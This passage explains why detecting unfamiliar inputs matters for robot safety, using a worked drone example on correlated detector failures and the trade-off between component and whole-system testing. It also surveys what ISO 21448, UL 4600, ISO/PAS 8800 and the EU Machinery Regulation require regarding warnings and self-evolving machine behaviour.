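Sinha and colleagues argue that detecting unusual data matters only through its effect on the whole robot. They consider estimating a model's uncertainty about its inputs an important first step but "not sufficient", because the same error can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. They want uncertainty measures that reflect the robot's goal, such as how well a drone will land. They also note that good results on image datasets often don't show how a method would affect a robot that acts on its predictions.

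One question is how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure. Suppose a drone takes three images of each obstacle and crashes if its detector misses the obstacle in all three. If the detector misses obstacles in 10% of images at random, the drone hits about one obstacle in 1,000. Another detector works perfectly by day but misses every obstacle at night, when the drone takes 10% of its images. Its average error is also 10%, but the drone hits every obstacle it meets at night. The two detectors would score the same on a test that measured only average error.

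Guarantees about individual components are still useful. Testing a detector on 10,000 recorded images costs far less than flying a drone 10,000 times. If the drone crashes, component tests can help engineers find the part at fault. After changing one part, they can retest only that part, whereas retesting the whole robot would take another 300 flights.

Guarantees for the whole robot are also hard to get. Sinha and colleagues call provable guarantees "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot identify everything in the environment that affects the learned components. A guarantee for one component, such as a conformal limit on false alarms, needs fewer assumptions.

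The failure rates guaranteed for each component can be multiplied only if the components fail independently. If a detector misses 1% of dangers and the fallback fails 1% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. But if both rely on a camera that cannot see in the dark, that chance could be as high as 1%.

Using the formula for the value of a warning requires both component tests and tests of the whole robot. Component tests can estimate the detection and false alarm rates, but the share of detected cases that would have failed and the share that the fallback saves depend on the whole robot. It makes sense to use component tests to choose and repair a detector, and tests of the whole robot to decide whether to deploy it.

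### What standards for driverless vehicles ask

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats detecting unfamiliar data as part of demonstrating safety throughout a system's life. Standards for driverless vehicles are similarly broad and let manufacturers decide whether to include a warning in their safety evidence.

- **ISO 21448.** ISO (2022), the international standards body, deals here with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera's failure to recognise an unusual object. The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, and the latter includes an evaluation of the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones. Its design measures include restricting what the vehicle does and handing over control. A warning of missing data could trigger either measure, but the clause headings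 do not name such a warning as a requirement.
- **UL 4600.** The third edition dates from March 2023 and covers products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is safe for a particular use and environment. UL explains that the argument must show credibly that the vehicle will detect relevant objects within its intended operating conditions, whatever sensors it uses. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that the standard requires no specific technology, so it does not require an uncertainty estimate.
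- **ISO/PAS 8800.** This specification from December 2024 covers AI in road vehicles. It is voluntary, so it does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to install a warning.

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are also voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient for the higher levels of automation and recommends UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements. Underwriters Laboratories' scope statement for UL 4600 describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

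### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is binding law and will apply in full from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the current Machinery Directive. It covers warehouse robots and many other working machines, but excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and some household appliances.

The regulation comes closest to requiring a warning in its rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which moves and works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must let a supervisor monitor it remotely and must be unable to operate while that function is inactive. The machine must also send information that alerts the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations present or impending" that need intervention.

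The regulation requires situations to be reported but does not mention a model's uncertainty. An obstacle sensor or a fault monitor could supply many of the alerts. But if a robot's model made a wrong prediction with high confidence in an unforeseen situation, the robot would send no alert unless something else detected the problem. A manufacturer that relies on learned models may therefore well need a check for situations the model lacks data on.

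Several other provisions affect robots in unfamiliar conditions:

- **People and obstacles.** An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. A robot in an enclosed zone could meet this requirement without estimating uncertainty.
- **Remote help.** The machine's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave those functions to a person who might answer late.
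- **Learning in use.** If a machine's behaviour is "self-evolving", its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The machine must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it learns. This would rule out unrestricted exploration on a customer's site.
- **Learned safety functions.** Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning have to go through specific conformity assessment procedures. The regulation's list of definitions does not explain "self-evolving", which leaves it unclear whether the term covers a safety filter whose network stays fixed after training.

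Most of the safety requirements apply only under the conditions the manufacturer foresees and in foreseeable abnormal situations. A situation can be foreseeable even if the robot has no data on it. For example, snow in a Helsinki goods yard is foreseeable even if all the manufacturer's training runs took place in summer.

In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery out of the direct high-risk regime of its AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the replacement provision, under which the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about 18 months before these additions do.

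The AI Act's requirements address risks such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, so the additions may affect how manufacturers handle missing data. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply. As of August 2026, there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation itself.
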